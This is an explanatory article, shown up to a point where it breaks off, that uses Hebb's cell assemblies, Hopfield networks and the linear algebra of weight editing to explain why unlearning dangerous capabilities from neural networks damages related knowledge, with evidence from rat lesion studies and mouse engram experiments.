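# Overlapping cell assemblies as a model of why dangerous capabilities are hard to remove from neural networks

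## What did Hebb and Allport propose, and what might it explain about neural networks?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained neural network so that it loses some chosen knowledge or ability and keeps the rest. A large language model trained on most of the public literature in biology can help a student through a virology course, but some of the same training might help someone who wants to build a weapon. Developers would like to remove only the dangerous knowledge, but attempts to do this often make the model worse at both weapons questions and ordinary biology.

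Donald Hebb proposed in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949) that the brain holds a memory as a *cell assembly*, a group of neurons joined by strengthened connections that tends to become active as a whole. One neuron can belong to several assemblies. In 1985 the psychologist Alan Allport described learned patterns whose elements switch one another on, and called such a pattern an *engram*, an older word for the physical trace of a memory. If a trained network stores what it has learned in a similar way, with many items sharing the same connections, removing one item would damage the others, which could explain why dangerous capabilities are hard to remove.

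### Lashley's search for the memory trace

The idea of the cell assembly grew out of the American psychologist Karl Lashley's failed search for where in a rat's brain a learned habit is stored. Over some thirty years, he trained rats on mazes and other tasks, cut away part of the cortex (the brain's outer layer), and counted the errors they made afterwards. Removing or disabling a part to see what function is lost is called *ablation*. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* describes his best-known results, from 1929, which cover mazes of three levels of difficulty and six degrees of ablation. The effect depended heavily on how much tissue he removed and hardly at all on where he removed it. According to Smith's *Course Handout* (2004), a 30% lesion at the front of the cortex typically did as much harm as a 30% lesion in the parietal region, further back.

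Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, reported that small lesions caused no symptoms or only temporary ones. Larger lesions usually caused amnesia for many activities at once. In some experiments the amnesia was proportional to the size of the injury and, within wide limits, did not depend on its location. Long fixed pathways did not seem to matter much either, since the most capable rat he had studied was one whose cortex he had divided along the whole length of each hemisphere, severing the fibres underneath. Lashley recognized that the cells for a habit might be scattered widely and evenly, which wouldுexplain these results. But he concluded from other results, on how fast injured rats learned and how well they remembered, that memory is a property of the total mass of tissue and not of individual cells.

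Lashley could not remove one habit on its own, because a small cut removed nothing and a cut large enough to work removed other habits too. The finding is weaker than it sounds, though. Later re-analysis of data from Lashley's own animals raised doubts about whether location mattered so little. Rats can also learn a maze by sight, touch and smell together, so a large cut may deprive them of several cues at once, which reveals little about how the cortex stores any one of them. *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) also reports that Lashley's 1950 summary described memories as distributed within functional areas of the cortex, not across all of it.

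Hebb knew this work at first hand because he left McGill University in 1934 to finish his doctorate under Lashley, at Chicago and then at Harvard (Brown, 2020, *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*). He came to disagree with Lashley about what the lesions meant. Hebb granted that when removing blocks of cortex impairs one habit, it impairs others too. But that would also happen if each memory consisted of particular cells, provided they lay far apart. He credited Lashley with noticing this possibility, and he declined to treat the lesions as crucial evidence either way.

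### Hebb's rule and the cell assembly

Hebb gave two reasons for thinking that a memory must be a physical change in particular cells. If a memory were only a pattern of ongoing activity with no fixed place, like an eddy in a millpond, the many memories in one cortex would distort each other far more than they do. Epileptic seizures and concussions, which severely disrupt the cortex, should also erase old memories, but they can leave them with no detectable change.

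His learning rule describes the change. When one cell is near enough to excite another and repeatedly takes part in firing it, some growth or metabolic change in one or both cells makes the first more effective at firing the second. Hebb stated this in words. The usual modern formula is

Δw<sub>ij</sub> = η · x<sub>i</sub> · x<sub>j</sub>

where w<sub>ij</sub> is the strength of the connection from cell j to cell i, Δw<sub>ij</sub> is the change in that strength, x<sub>i</sub> and x<sub>j</sub> are the activities of the two cells, and η is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning. With η at 0.1 and both cells at activity 1, ten repetitions add 1 to the connection. If either cell stays silent, at 0, nothing changes. The formula does lose something. In Hebb's wording the first cell has to help fire the second, which implies an order, while the product comes out the same whichever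 cell fires first.

Seeing the same thing many times excites a large number of cells together, and Hebb's rule gradually links them into an assembly. Hebb compared the assembly to an irregular three-dimensional lattice in which any junction may connect with any other. Activity can circulate in it for perhaps half a second after the stimulus ends. Because the assembly has many parallel paths, it can keep working after brain damage destroys some of them.

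Hebb illustrated the safety margin with an assembly that needs n pathways at some point, in tissue that provides n + 4. At any moment a few pathways are recovering from having just fired, and the assembly works as long as that number is four or fewer. If a change in blood chemistry raises it to five or six, the assembly stops working until enough pathways recover. Hebb thought that older memories probably had wider margins. By the same arithmetic, when someone tries to remove a capability deliberately, damage within the margin would not show in behaviour, and damage slightly beyond it could look like complete loss.

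Hebb wrote rather little about cells shared between assemblies. In a chapter on pain and hunger, he says plainly that a cell "may enter into more than one assembly, at different times", and that the timing of other cells decides which assembly it joins. He used this to explain why a chemical change that upsets timing should disorganise behaviour.

Hebb also describes how an animal learns to see a triangle. Looking at each corner excites a set of cells. Chance wiring determines which ones, so the three sets must share some cells, and at first they interfere with one another. As the animal learns, each assembly loses the cells whose firing depends on which corner the animal looked at just before, and keeps the ones that fire reliably. Eventually each assembly can be active without the others. This separation depends on the eyes moving between the corners in random order. If the animal always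 looked at A, then B, then C, the assembly for B would gain cells that fire partly because of activity left over from A, and the two assemblies could not become distinct.

In Hebb's account, two entangled memories separate if their subjects appear separately in experience, so it would be a mistake to cite him for the view that stored items stay entangled forever. Applying his account to language models is a large jump, but it would suggest that a dangerous subject is hardest to separate from a harmless one when the two nearly always appear together in the training text.

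### Allport's engram

Hebb's 1949 rule only strengthens connections. Milner (1957), a former student of Hebb's, worked out the problem this causes. In a cortical network whose cells excite one another without inhibition, a small rise in activity grows until every cell is firing as fast as it can. The network's two stable states are fully on and fully off, and neither is a cell assembly. Hebb had included inhibition in his earlier work. Brown quotes his master's thesis, written seventeen years before his 1949 book, in which an excited neuron increases its discharge to active neurons and decreases it to inactive ones. By 1934 Hebb had a well-developed idea of inhibitory connections, but he later dropped it.

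Allport's version includes negative connections. Smith reproduces a short passage on engrams from Allport's chapter *Distributed memory, modular subsystems and dysphasia* (1985). When a system's inputs repeatedly produce the same pattern of activity, the active elements in the pattern become more strongly linked. Each one tends to turn on the others and, through negative weights, to turn off elements outside the pattern. Allport called such a pattern *auto-associated*, and this is what he meant by an engram. Hebb's formula gives the same result if active elements count as +1 and inactive elements as −1. The product of two elements is then positive when they are in the same state and negative when they are in opposite states, so the connection between them becomes more positive or more negative to match.

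Allport was trying to explain dysphasia, the partial loss of language after brain damage. He treated the meaning of a word as a pattern spread over several subsystems, the same ones that deal with how a thing looks, how it feels and what people do with it. An injury to one subsystem should weaken one sort of knowledge across many words, without necessarily deleting any single word. His theory was about accidental damage, and neither he nor Hebb was asking how to remove one memory on purpose.

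Some of the consequences Allport drew still bear on that question. Activating part of an engram is enough to recall the whole, so a memory might survive the loss of many of its connections and return when something activates the rest. Networks of this kind also respond to what related examples have in common, even if that common pattern never occurred by itself in training. Smith lists another consequence, that many engrams can share the same connections without interfering. If that were always true, overlap could not explain why unlearning is difficult, because engrams that never interfere could be removed one at a time. But Allport required the patterns to be uncorrelated, a condition Smith's summary omits. Roughly, knowing whether an element is active in one pattern must not help predict whether it is active in another. Patterns for closely related subjects are unlikely to meet that condition,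 and the more correlated two patterns are, the more they interfere with each other.

### Transformers and unlearning

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into short pieces called tokens, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Inside each layer, *attention heads* move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes how relevant each earlier token is and brings over a mixture of their information, weighted by relevance. *MLP layers* (short for multilayer perceptron) then work on each position separately. They multiply its list by a large table of numbers, suppress most of the negative results, and multiply what remains by a second table. After the last layer, the network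 produces a probability for every possible next token.

The numbers in those tables, and in similar ones inside the attention heads, are the network's *weights*. During training, a program repeatedly compares the predicted next token with the real one and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. *Activations* are the values the units take on a particular input, so they change with every sentence, while the finished model's weights stay fixed. In the comparison with the brain, weights correspond to Hebb's connection strengths and activations to the firing of his cells. Training by error differs from Hebb's rule, so the comparison has to rest on how the finished network stores things, not on how it learned them.

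Unlearning changes the weights again. The developer collects a *forget set*, data standing for what the model should lose, such as papers on making pathogens more dangerous, and a *retain set*, data standing for what it should keep. One simple method looks for weights w that make the following quantity small:

L<sub>retain</sub>(w) − λ · L<sub>forget</sub>(w)

L is the model's prediction error on each set, and λ sets how much weight forgetting gets. The minus sign rewards error on the forget set. *Collateral damage* is the performance the model loses on material it should have kept. If it answered 80% of a set of ordinary biology questions correctly before unlearning and 70% afterwards, the collateral damage on that test is ten percentage points. The damage is most likely to affect *adjacent knowledge*, which is closely related to the forget set but should be kept, such as medicine when the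 developer removes parts of biology. The retain set is only a sample of what the model should keep, and the formula doesn't protect knowledge outside that sample.

Developers usually care most about removing a *capability*, the ability to perform a type of task, which is harder to remove than a single fact. For example, the ability to work out why a laboratory culture keeps dying draws on many facts and habits of reasoning, nearly all of which have innocent uses.

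### The hypothesis, and three properties it tends to run together

The cell-assembly explanation of collateral damage is that a network stores each item across many connections, and different items share many of those connections. Changing them enough to remove one item therefore harms the others, especially those that overlap with it most. Applying Hebb and Allport to unlearning is an interpretation. Writers have long connected cell assemblies with artificial neural networks (Smith treats the two subjects as having merged), but no serious published work appears to use either man's account to explain why unlearning does collateral damage.

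The chain is easy to believe partly because "distributed" can mean several things. It can mean that a memory is spread over many connections, that it shares them with other memories, or just that nobody has found it. All of these make removal difficult, and people slide from one to another without noticing. They lead to different expectations:

| Property | What it means | What to expect from removal |
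|---|---|---|
| Spread | One item uses many connections, whether or not other items use them too | A small change does little. Full removal takes many changes, but neighbouring items can survive it |
| Shared | Several items use the same connections | Neighbours suffer even if the developer knows exactly which connections hold the item, and they suffer more the greater the overlap |
| Location unknown | Nobody knows which connections hold the item | The change hits bystanders, related or not, and a better map reduces the harm |

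Only the sharing of connections between memories supports the last step of the argument. Someone with a complete map could cleanly delete a memory spread over a million connections if nothing else used them. Even a memory stored in a few connections of its own could be impossible to remove without other damage if nobody knew which connections they were.

Lashley's experiments on rats cannot show whether two habits shared cells or used separate cells that were intermingled. Hebb's account of the visual cortex explains why. He argued that two different sights arouse roughly the same region of tissue but different cells within it, and that the two groups of cells are intermingled. Removing a block of that tissue would damage both memories even if they had no cells in common, so the rat would lose both habits, just as it would if they shared cells. Only an instrument fine enough to reach single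 cells or connections could distinguish the two cases.

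## Why would removing one memory from shared connections damage the others?

Lashley could not target single cells with his knife, but a researcher can do so in a mathematical model of a memory network. The researcher can remove a memory by deleting its cells, deleting connections, or subtracting from each connection whatever that memory added to it. These methods harm neighbouring memories by very different amounts, even when every connection serves every memory.

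### Deleting the cells of one assembly

In a network of 10,000 cells where each memory is an assembly of 200 cells chosen at random, each cell has a 2% chance of belonging to any particular assembly, so two assemblies A and B share about 4 cells. Deleting all 200 of A's cells removes A, along with about 4 of B's 200 cells. Part of an assembly is enough to activate the rest, so B should barely change.

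Suppose memories A and B each use 200 cells and share 100 of them. Deleting A removes the shared cells, so each of B's remaining cells gets about half the input it used to get from the others. Whether B survives depends on how much input a cell needs to fire. If a quarter of the full input is enough, the remaining 100 cells can keep one another active, but if a cell needs 60%, B is lost.

Some evidence on how much real assemblies overlap comes from people with severe epilepsy. Before surgery, doctors record from electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. Some cells there respond to a single person or place in many forms, such as a picture of the Sydney Opera House and its written name. Gastaldi and Gerstner (2024), in *A computational framework for memory engrams*, calculate the overlap for a region of 200,000 cells. If about 0.23% of cells take part in each concept,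 the opera house has about 460 cells and shares one or two of them with an unrelated concept, the Tower of Pisa.

*When shared concept cells support associations* (Gastaldi, Schwalger and colleagues, 2021) cites recordings in which unrelated concepts shared less than 1% of their cells and associated ones shared about 4–5%. In the example with 460 cells, 4–5% is roughly 20 cells. Deleting one concept would therefore remove only about a twentieth of a closely associated concept's cells. But the deletion would affect many concepts, because some of the 4,066 human neurons analysed in the paper responded to ten or more of the concepts in the experiment.

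They also calculated how far two assemblies can overlap before they merge. When A is active, the cells it shares with B are active too, and these excite the rest of B. If the overlap is large enough, B switches on whenever A does, and the network no longer has a state in which only one of them is active. The maximum overlap c<sub>max</sub> obeys

c<sub>max</sub> ≤ γ + (1 − γ) · θ

where γ is the fraction of all cells in one assembly and θ is the firing threshold, as a fraction of the input a cell gets from a fully active assembly. With γ at 0.002 and θ at 0.25 the bound is about 25%. The actual maximum for the parameters they chose was 22%.

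In another version of the model, where overall activity inhibits every cell, the two memories merged at 50% overlap. They could be active together only if they shared at least 5% of their cells, which is close to the overlap in the human recordings. This suggests that shared cells may link associated memories, so deleting those cells might break the link even if both memories survived.

Two assemblies with a 50% overlap are therefore at or past the point of merging in both versions. If memories have to stay separate enough to recall one at a time, they can share only a fairly modest fraction of their cells, so deleting one can do only fairly modest damage to the others. However, the human figures come from a part of the brain where unusually few cells respond to each thing, and networks can also store memories in patterns that involve every cell.

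### Deleting connections

Deleting only the connections inside A does less damage than deleting its cells. A connection joins two cells, so it lies inside both assemblies only if they share both cells. Suppose that every cell in an assembly connects to every other. The 200 cells of A then have 200 × 199 = 39,800 connections among them, counting each direction separately. If A and B share 4 cells, only 12 of those connections, or 0.03%, also lie inside B. If they share 100 cells, 9,900 do, or about a quarter. In general, if B contains a fraction c of A's cells, it contains roughly c² of A's connections.

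No such saving is possible in the best-known mathematical model of auto-association, which Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, introduced. Each memory there is a pattern across all N cells, with about half of them on. To recall a memory, someone sets the cells to a partial or damaged version of it. The cells then update one at a time in random order, each switching on if its total input is positive and off if it is negative, until nothing changes. If on counts as +1 and off as −1, the rule for storing n memories is

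T<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>s</sub> μ<sub>i</sub><sup>s</sup> · μ<sub>j</sub><sup>s</sup>

T<sub>ij</sub> is the strength of the connection from cell j to cell i, and μ<sub>i</sub><sup>s</sup> is the state of cell i in memory s. No cell connects to itself. The rule adds up Hebb's product over all the memories, and it produces negative connections as well as positive ones, as Allport wanted. Each memory changes every connection by +1 or −1.

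When the network is in the state of memory t, the input to cell i is

(N − 1) · μ<sub>i</sub><sup>t</sup> + Σ<sub>s≠t</sub> μ<sub>i</sub><sup>s</sup> · (Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> μ<sub>j</sub><sup>s</sup> · μ<sub>j</sub><sup>t</sup>)

The part before the plus sign is the signal, which pushes the cell towards its correct state. The rest is *crosstalk*, the effect of all the other memories on this one. If the memories are random, most of the crosstalk cancels out, and its typical size is √((n − 1)(N − 1)). For a network of 1,000 cells with 41 memories, the signal is 999 and the crosstalk is about 200. When the signal is five times the typical crosstalk, a cell almost never ends up in the wrong state. Crosstalk grows as memories are added, and Hopfield found that errors became severe at about 0.15N memories. In later theory, the limit for very large networks is about 0.14N, according to *Analysis of the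 Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning* (2026).

If someone now deletes half the connections at random, the signal falls by half, to about 500. Crosstalk falls only to about 141, because the typical size of a random sum shrinks with the square root of the number of terms. The ratio of signal to crosstalk is now about 3.5 to one for all 41 memories. Only about one cell in 5,000 gets a push in the wrong direction, so every memory is still there. After 90% of the connections are deleted, the ratio is about 1.6 to one. Around 57 of the 1,000 cells get the wrong push at the first step, their errors cause more errors, and all the memories begin to fail together.

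Engineers call this *graceful degradation*. Hopfield simulated a version of it by keeping only one direction of each two-way connection. Errors became more common, but the network still settled into stable states, and his analysis gave the same drop in the ratio as above, a factor of √2. Gastaldi and colleagues removed 20% of the connections in their model, which uses much smaller assemblies, and recall still worked once they rescaled the rest. Lashley saw much the same pattern in rats with brain lesions.

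Random deletion weakens all the memories a little and can't be aimed at any one of them. The damage is equal only if the memories are random. In *Uninformative memories will prevail*, Kropff and Treves (2007) studied networks that store correlated memories and found that the most informative ones were the most sensitive to damage. They connected this to patients with brain damage, who usually lose concepts of living things more easily than concepts of non-living things. Random damage to a network might therefore remove a dangerous capability before or after its harmless neighbours, and whoever did the damage couldn't choose which.

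### Subtracting one memory from the weights

Deleting a connection throws away what every memory contributed to it. Suppose memories A, B and C each added +1 to some connection, which now has strength 3. Deletion takes it to 0. But someone who knows that A added 1 can subtract just that and leave 2, which is exactly what B and C put there. Doing the same at every connection gives

T′<sub>ij</sub> = T<sub>ij</sub> − μ<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup> · μ<sub>j</sub><sup>A</sup>

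These are the weights the network would have if it had never learned A. The match is exact however much A overlaps with the other memories. Removing A even helps the other memories slightly, because A no longer adds to their crosstalk. In the network with 41 memories, the ratio of signal to crosstalk rises from 5.00 to 5.06.

Memories very similar to A can gain much more. Hopfield stored eight memories in a network of 100 cells, where two random memories differ in about 50 cells, and deliberately made one memory similar to another. When the two differed in 30 cells, both were usually stable. When they differed in 20, they usually stayed distinct but shifted, and when they differed in 10, they often fused.

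The crosstalk formula shows why removing a memory can repair its closest neighbour. If two memories differ in only 10 of 100 cells, each opposes the other on those 10 cells with a strength of about 80, against a signal of 99. A little crosstalk from the other six memories is then enough to flip some of those cells. Subtracting one of the fused pair removes the opposition and makes the other memory stable again.

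In Hopfield's network, every memory uses every connection, yet anyone who knows a pattern exactly can remove it without damaging the others. Sharing connections is therefore not enough to cause collateral damage, and the argument from cell assemblies needs another premise.

Subtracting one memory leaves the others intact only if the weights are a plain sum of what each memory added, and even small departures from this cause damage. Hopfield also considered connections that can only take whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. If a connection is already at 3 when the network learns A, A's +1 has no effect. Subtracting 1 later would remove strength that came from other memories.

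Early work in this field used the word "unlearning" for a different purpose. In *'Unlearning' has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983) repeatedly started a network from random states and subtracted a small amount of whatever pattern it settled into. This weakened false memories and evened out how easily the real ones could be recalled, although too much unlearning would destroy them all.

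### What changes when training fits all the memories together

Training a transformer doesn't add up separate contributions. It adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error, and a single table of weights is enough to show what difference this makes. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, describe a common interpretation of the second table in each MLP layer as a store of keys and values. The list of numbers that enters the table is the *key*, which might encode "the latest Olympic Games were held in". The list that comes out is the *value*, which might encode "Paris". (Researchers have also compared attention heads to Hopfield networks, but the MLP table is simpler to work with.)

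Let W be the table, and let k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub> be two keys of length 1. Their overlap is the cosine c of the angle between them, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. Training has fitted W so that it turns k<sub>1</sub> into v<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub> into v<sub>2</sub>. To erase the first item, someone has to change W so that k<sub>1</sub> produces zero. The smallest change that does this gives

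W′ = W − v<sub>1</sub>k<sub>1</sub>ᵀ

where v<sub>1</sub>k<sub>1</sub>ᵀ is the table of every number in v<sub>1</sub> times every number in k<sub>1</sub>. The size of this change, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is |v<sub>1</sub>|, the length of v<sub>1</sub>. Nothing smaller would work, since the change has to move the output for a key of length 1 by that much. But it also affects k<sub>2</sub>, whose output becomes

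W′k<sub>2</sub> = v<sub>2</sub> − c · v<sub>1</sub>

Removing one item leaves a second unharmed if their keys are perpendicular. Otherwise, the second item's output is wrong by an amount proportional to the overlap between the keys, as the cell-assembly explanation predicts.

It's possible to avoid this by requiring that the change have no effect on k<sub>2</sub>. The change can then act only on the part of k<sub>1</sub> that is perpendicular to k<sub>2</sub>, and that part has length √(1 − c²). Getting the same effect from a shorter vector takes a larger change, of size

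|v<sub>1</sub>| / √(1 − c²)

The required size is 1.25 times |v<sub>1</sub>| at c = 0.6, 3.2 times at 0.95, and about 7 times at 0.99. It goes to infinity as the two keys become identical.

A small example shows where the damage comes from. The two keys are k<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0) and k<sub>2</sub> = (0.6, 0.8), so c is 0.6, and the correct output for both is 10. The output is the first weight times the key's first number, plus the second weight times the key's second number.

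| Weights | Values | Output for k<sub>1</sub> | Output for k<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on k<sub>2</sub> alone | (6, 8) | 6 | 10 |
| Hebbian sum of both items | (16, 8) | 16 | 16 |
| Hebbian sum, minus 10 · k<sub>1</sub> | (6, 8) | 6 | 10 |
| Joint fit to both items | (10, 5) | 10 | 10 |
| Joint fit, minus 10 · k<sub>1</sub> | (0, 5) | 0 | 4 |
| Joint fit, k<sub>1</sub> erased and k<sub>2</sub> protected | (0, 12.5) | 0 | 10 |

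The Hebbian sum outputs 16 for each item instead of 10, because each item adds 0.6 × 10 = 6 to the other's output. Still, subtracting the first item leaves exactly the weights that come from training on k<sub>2</sub> alone. The joint fit gets both outputs right. In that fit, the weight for k<sub>1</sub> already supplies 6 of the 10 that k<sub>2</sub> should produce, so the other weight only has to supply 4. Subtracting the first item from the joint fit also removes that 6, which leaves k<sub>2</sub> with an output of 4.

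A network trained only on k<sub>2</sub> still outputs 6 for k<sub>1</sub> because the two keys are similar. This output is partly correct even though the network never encountered the first item, so forcing the output to zero is a different goal from restoring the network to how it would have been without that item. If the aim is to remove a dangerous capability, the partly correct output could also be a problem.

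### Why the pieces no longer come apart

The general form of the joint fit is the *pseudo-inverse rule*. It can store related memories, which Hopfield's sum stores poorly. *Inferring Concepts from Noisy Examples in Hopfield-like Neural Networks* (2026) describes how, when many examples come from the same underlying concept, their overlaps act as noise and drastically reduce how much the standard Hopfield network can store. With the pseudo-inverse rule, a network can keep correlated patterns stable as long as there are fewer patterns than cells.

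Johannet, Personnaz and colleagues, in *Specification and Implementation of a Digital Hopfield-Type Associative Memory with On-Chip Training*, arrived at these weights step by step with the Widrow-Hoff rule, a simple form of gradient descent. Each time the network sees a pattern σ, the connection from cell j to cell i changes by

ΔC<sub>ij</sub> = (1/N) · (σ<sub>i</sub> − u<sub>i</sub>) · σ<sub>j</sub>

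where u<sub>i</sub> is the input that cell i already gets from the existing weights. Without u<sub>i</sub> this would be Hebb's rule. With it, the rule only corrects what is still wrong, and that depends on everything the network has learned so far. If other memories already give cell i the right input, the new pattern adds nothing to its connections. If they give it too much, the new pattern reduces it.

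When the patterns are perpendicular to one another, the network can store them in one pass, and each adds its own separate piece to the connections, as in Hopfield's sum. Correlated patterns need many passes, and each pass adjusts every memory to fit the others. In simulations where the patterns had a modest average cosine of 0.16 with one another, the number of passes rose almost with the square of the number of cells.

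It is still possible to write the finished weights as one term for each item. In the two-key example, they are

W = v<sub>1</sub>a<sub>1</sub>ᵀ + v<sub>2</sub>a<sub>2</sub>ᵀ, with a<sub>1</sub> = (k<sub>1</sub> − c · k<sub>2</sub>) / (1 − c²) and a<sub>2</sub> = (k<sub>2</sub> − c · k<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − c²)

But each term now contains both keys. Subtracting the first item's term requires knowing k<sub>2</sub> as well as k<sub>1</sub>, and in a network with a million items it would require knowing a million keys. Even then, the remaining weights would differ from those produced by training on the second item alone, because a<sub>2</sub> still contains a correction for k<sub>1</sub>.

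Removing one memory damages the others when the memories overlap and the network has fitted them jointly. Perpendicular memories separate cleanly under either joint fitting or simple addition, and overlapping memories separate cleanly if the network only adds them up. Hopfield's rule adds them up, which keeps memories separable but confuses similar ones during recall. Joint fitting removes this confusion by making each memory's storage depend on the others. As a result, the better a network is at keeping related subjects apart when it answers questions, the less its weights may resemble a sum of separate contributions.

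Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out the same interference for a jointly fitted table with any number of keys. They started from a formula that Meng and colleagues had derived in 2022, which changes one item while disturbing the rest as little as possible overall. If an edit of this kind changes the output for key k<sub>i</sub> by some amount, the output for another key k<sub>j</sub> changes by that amount times

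p(k<sub>i</sub>, k<sub>j</sub>) = (k<sub>i</sub>ᵀC<sup>−1</sup>k<sub>j</sub>) / (k<sub>i</sub>ᵀC<sup>−1</sup>k<sub>i</sub>)

where C is the table of keys multiplied by its own transpose, KKᵀ. This takes the place of the cosine c in the two-key example. The factor C<sup>−1</sup> gives less weight to directions that many keys use, so two keys don't count as similar merely because both contain something that nearly all keys contain. Interference disappears only if the keys are perpendicular by this measure.

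Hu and colleagues calculated p for 128 pieces of knowledge in eleven language models, the largest with 13 billion weights, which is small by today's standards. For most pairs p was near zero, but for a few it was close to 1. Larger models had less interference. In the first layer of four models, p was above 0.95 for the keys for Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, both native speakers of Russian. Changing Mayakovsky's native language to French in that layer would change Bukovsky's too. In one model, p was 1.00 for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1.

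The paper interprets such pairs as closely related knowledge. But in both pairs, the two items also end in the same characters, and the first layer has had little chance to use context, so the similarity may reflect spelling as much as meaning. Either way, low average interference between random facts offers limited reassurance to someone removing a whole subject. The facts around a dangerous capability are related to one another and to harmless ones, and interference is likely to be high between closely related facts.

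### Protecting many items at once

A real model has far more than one neighbour to protect. If K<sub>0</sub> is a table with one protected key in each column, a change Δ leaves all of their outputs alone when

ΔK<sub>0</sub> = 0

Such a change lies in the *null space* of the protected keys: it acts only in directions where none of them has a component. To edit facts under this condition, Fang and colleagues compute the change they want, then remove every part of it that would act on a protected key. This improved most of the editing methods they tried.

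The condition can make removal impossible. If k<sub>1</sub> is a combination of protected keys, then k<sub>1</sub> = K<sub>0</sub>a for some list of numbers a. Every permitted change then gives Δk<sub>1</sub> = ΔK<sub>0</sub>a = 0, so the output for k<sub>1</sub> can't change. The size formula gives the same result. With many protected keys, the smallest change that erases k<sub>1</sub> has size |v<sub>1</sub>| divided by the length of the part of k<sub>1</sub> that the protected keys don't cover. When that length is zero, no permitted change can erase k<sub>1</sub>, however large it is.

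In the two-number example, protecting one memory can damage another that isn't on the list of memories to keep. Suppose the example has a third key, k<sub>3</sub> = (0, 1), for which the jointly fitted weights (10, 5) give an output of 5. Because k<sub>3</sub> is perpendicular to k<sub>1</sub>, the simple erasure leaves its output at 5. Erasing k<sub>1</sub> while protecting k<sub>2</sub> changes the weights to (0, 12.5), which raises the output for k<sub>3</sub> to 12.5. Protection has moved the damage from k<sub>2</sub>, which is related to k<sub>1</sub> and on the list, to k<sub>3</sub>, which is neither. Larger weight changes can do more of this damage, so heavy overlap between the forget set and the retain set can also endanger knowledge outside both.

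If the developer also protects k<sub>3</sub>, they can no longer remove the output for k<sub>1</sub>, because k<sub>1</sub> = (k<sub>2</sub> − 0.8 · k<sub>3</sub>) / 0.6. Any weights that give 10 for k<sub>2</sub> and 5 for k<sub>3</sub> must give (10 − 4) / 0.6 = 10 for k<sub>1</sub>.

In practice, developers protect so many keys that hardly any direction is completely free. Fang and colleagues build K<sub>0</sub> from 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, many more than there are numbers in each key. They measure how much the protected keys use each direction. The result is rarely exactly zero, so they treat any direction below a cut-off of 0.01 as free. For unlearning, *KUDA* (2026) relaxes the condition with a similar cut-off.

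The cut-off allows some damage to the retained data so that there are more directions in which to forget. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, bound this damage for an unlearning method that inserts an extra table after some of the MLP layers. With a cut-off of γ (here a measure of how much the retained data use a direction), the total disturbance to the retained data is at most √γ times the size of the change. At γ = 0.01, it would be at most a tenth of the size of the change. A lower cut-off protects the retained data better but leaves fewer directions in which to forget. They also show that if the activations for the forget set have no component in the free directions, no permitted change can affect them. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) uses the term *null-space energy* for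 how much of an input lies in the free directions, which determines whether a protected update can still act on it.

*Nullify* (2026) describes a method that makes a language model forget by altering its activations while it runs, leaving the weights unchanged. The method includes a null-space restriction to preserve other abilities. On a benchmark about fictional authors, the full method kept the model's score for general usefulness a little over 0.6. Without the restriction, the score was 0.36 at the gentlest setting and 0.01 at a stronger one, and no setting achieved both forgetting and usefulness. Since the restricted method worked, some of the forget set's activity must have lain in directions that the retained material hardly used.

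The impossibility result holds for one table of weights with fixed keys. In a transformer, earlier layers produce the keys, so a developer could in principle change those layers until k<sub>1</sub> no longer falls among the protected keys. But the earlier layers also have shared weights, so moving k<sub>1</sub> without moving its neighbours is the same kind of problem. Between layers, the network also suppresses some numbers and keeps others, which can separate inputs that a single table could not. The algebra therefore doesn't determine how far a whole transformer can separate two subjects.

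## Can one of two overlapping memories be erased in a brain?

Unlike Lashley, neuroscientists since the late 2000s have been able to mark the individual cells involved in one of a mouse's memories and then kill them, silence them or make them fire. They can therefore remove one of two memories that share cells and see whether the other survives.

Most of these experiments use *fear conditioning*. A mouse hears a tone and gets a mild shock to its feet. Later the tone alone makes it freeze, meaning it stops all movement except breathing. Researchers measure the memory by how much time the mouse spends frozen. This learning depends on the lateral amygdala, a small region deep in the brain. Cells in the auditory cortex and the thalamus send it information about the tone through *synapses*, the junctions between neurons, which correspond to the connections in Hebb's theory.

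### Tagging the cells of one memory

When a neuron fires strongly, it switches on certain genes, including c-Fos. Researchers can make the same activity switch on an added gene, but only while the mouse is not eating the antibiotic doxycycline. They remove the drug from the mouse's food before training and put it back afterwards. Cells that were active in between then make the added gene's protein, which often responds to light. Light from an optical fibre makes cells with the protein channelrhodopsin-2 fire, and stops cells with archaerhodopsin from firing.

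Josselyn and Tonegawa (2020), in *Memory engrams*, call a neuron an engram cell if learning activates and changes it, and the original cue later reactivates it and brings back the memory. They describe the first experiment to revive a memory with light. Researchers tagged cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, while mice received shocks in one box. The mice later froze when the light came on in a different box, where they had never been shocked. The light had no effect if the researchers had blocked learning by silencing a connected region during training, so the freezing came from the memory, not a built-in fear reflex.

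*Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* explains that tagging marks whole neurons, and a neuron can have thousands of synapses. Tagging studies measure the overlap between two memories by counting the cells they share, so two overlapping memories could still use entirely different synapses on the same cell.

### Killing the cells of a fear memory

Han, Kushner and colleagues (2009), in *Selective erasure of a fear memory*, destroyed one memory by killing cells scattered among many others. They relied on CREB, a protein that switches on other genes and makes neurons easier to excite, rather than tagging cells by their activity. Earlier work had found that cells with extra CREB were about three times as likely as their neighbours to be active when a mouse learned or recalled a fear memory. The researchers injected the lateral amygdala with a virus that raised CREB in a small share of cells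 and made those cells vulnerable to diphtheria toxin, which mouse cells normally resist. Injecting the toxin after training killed only the infected cells.

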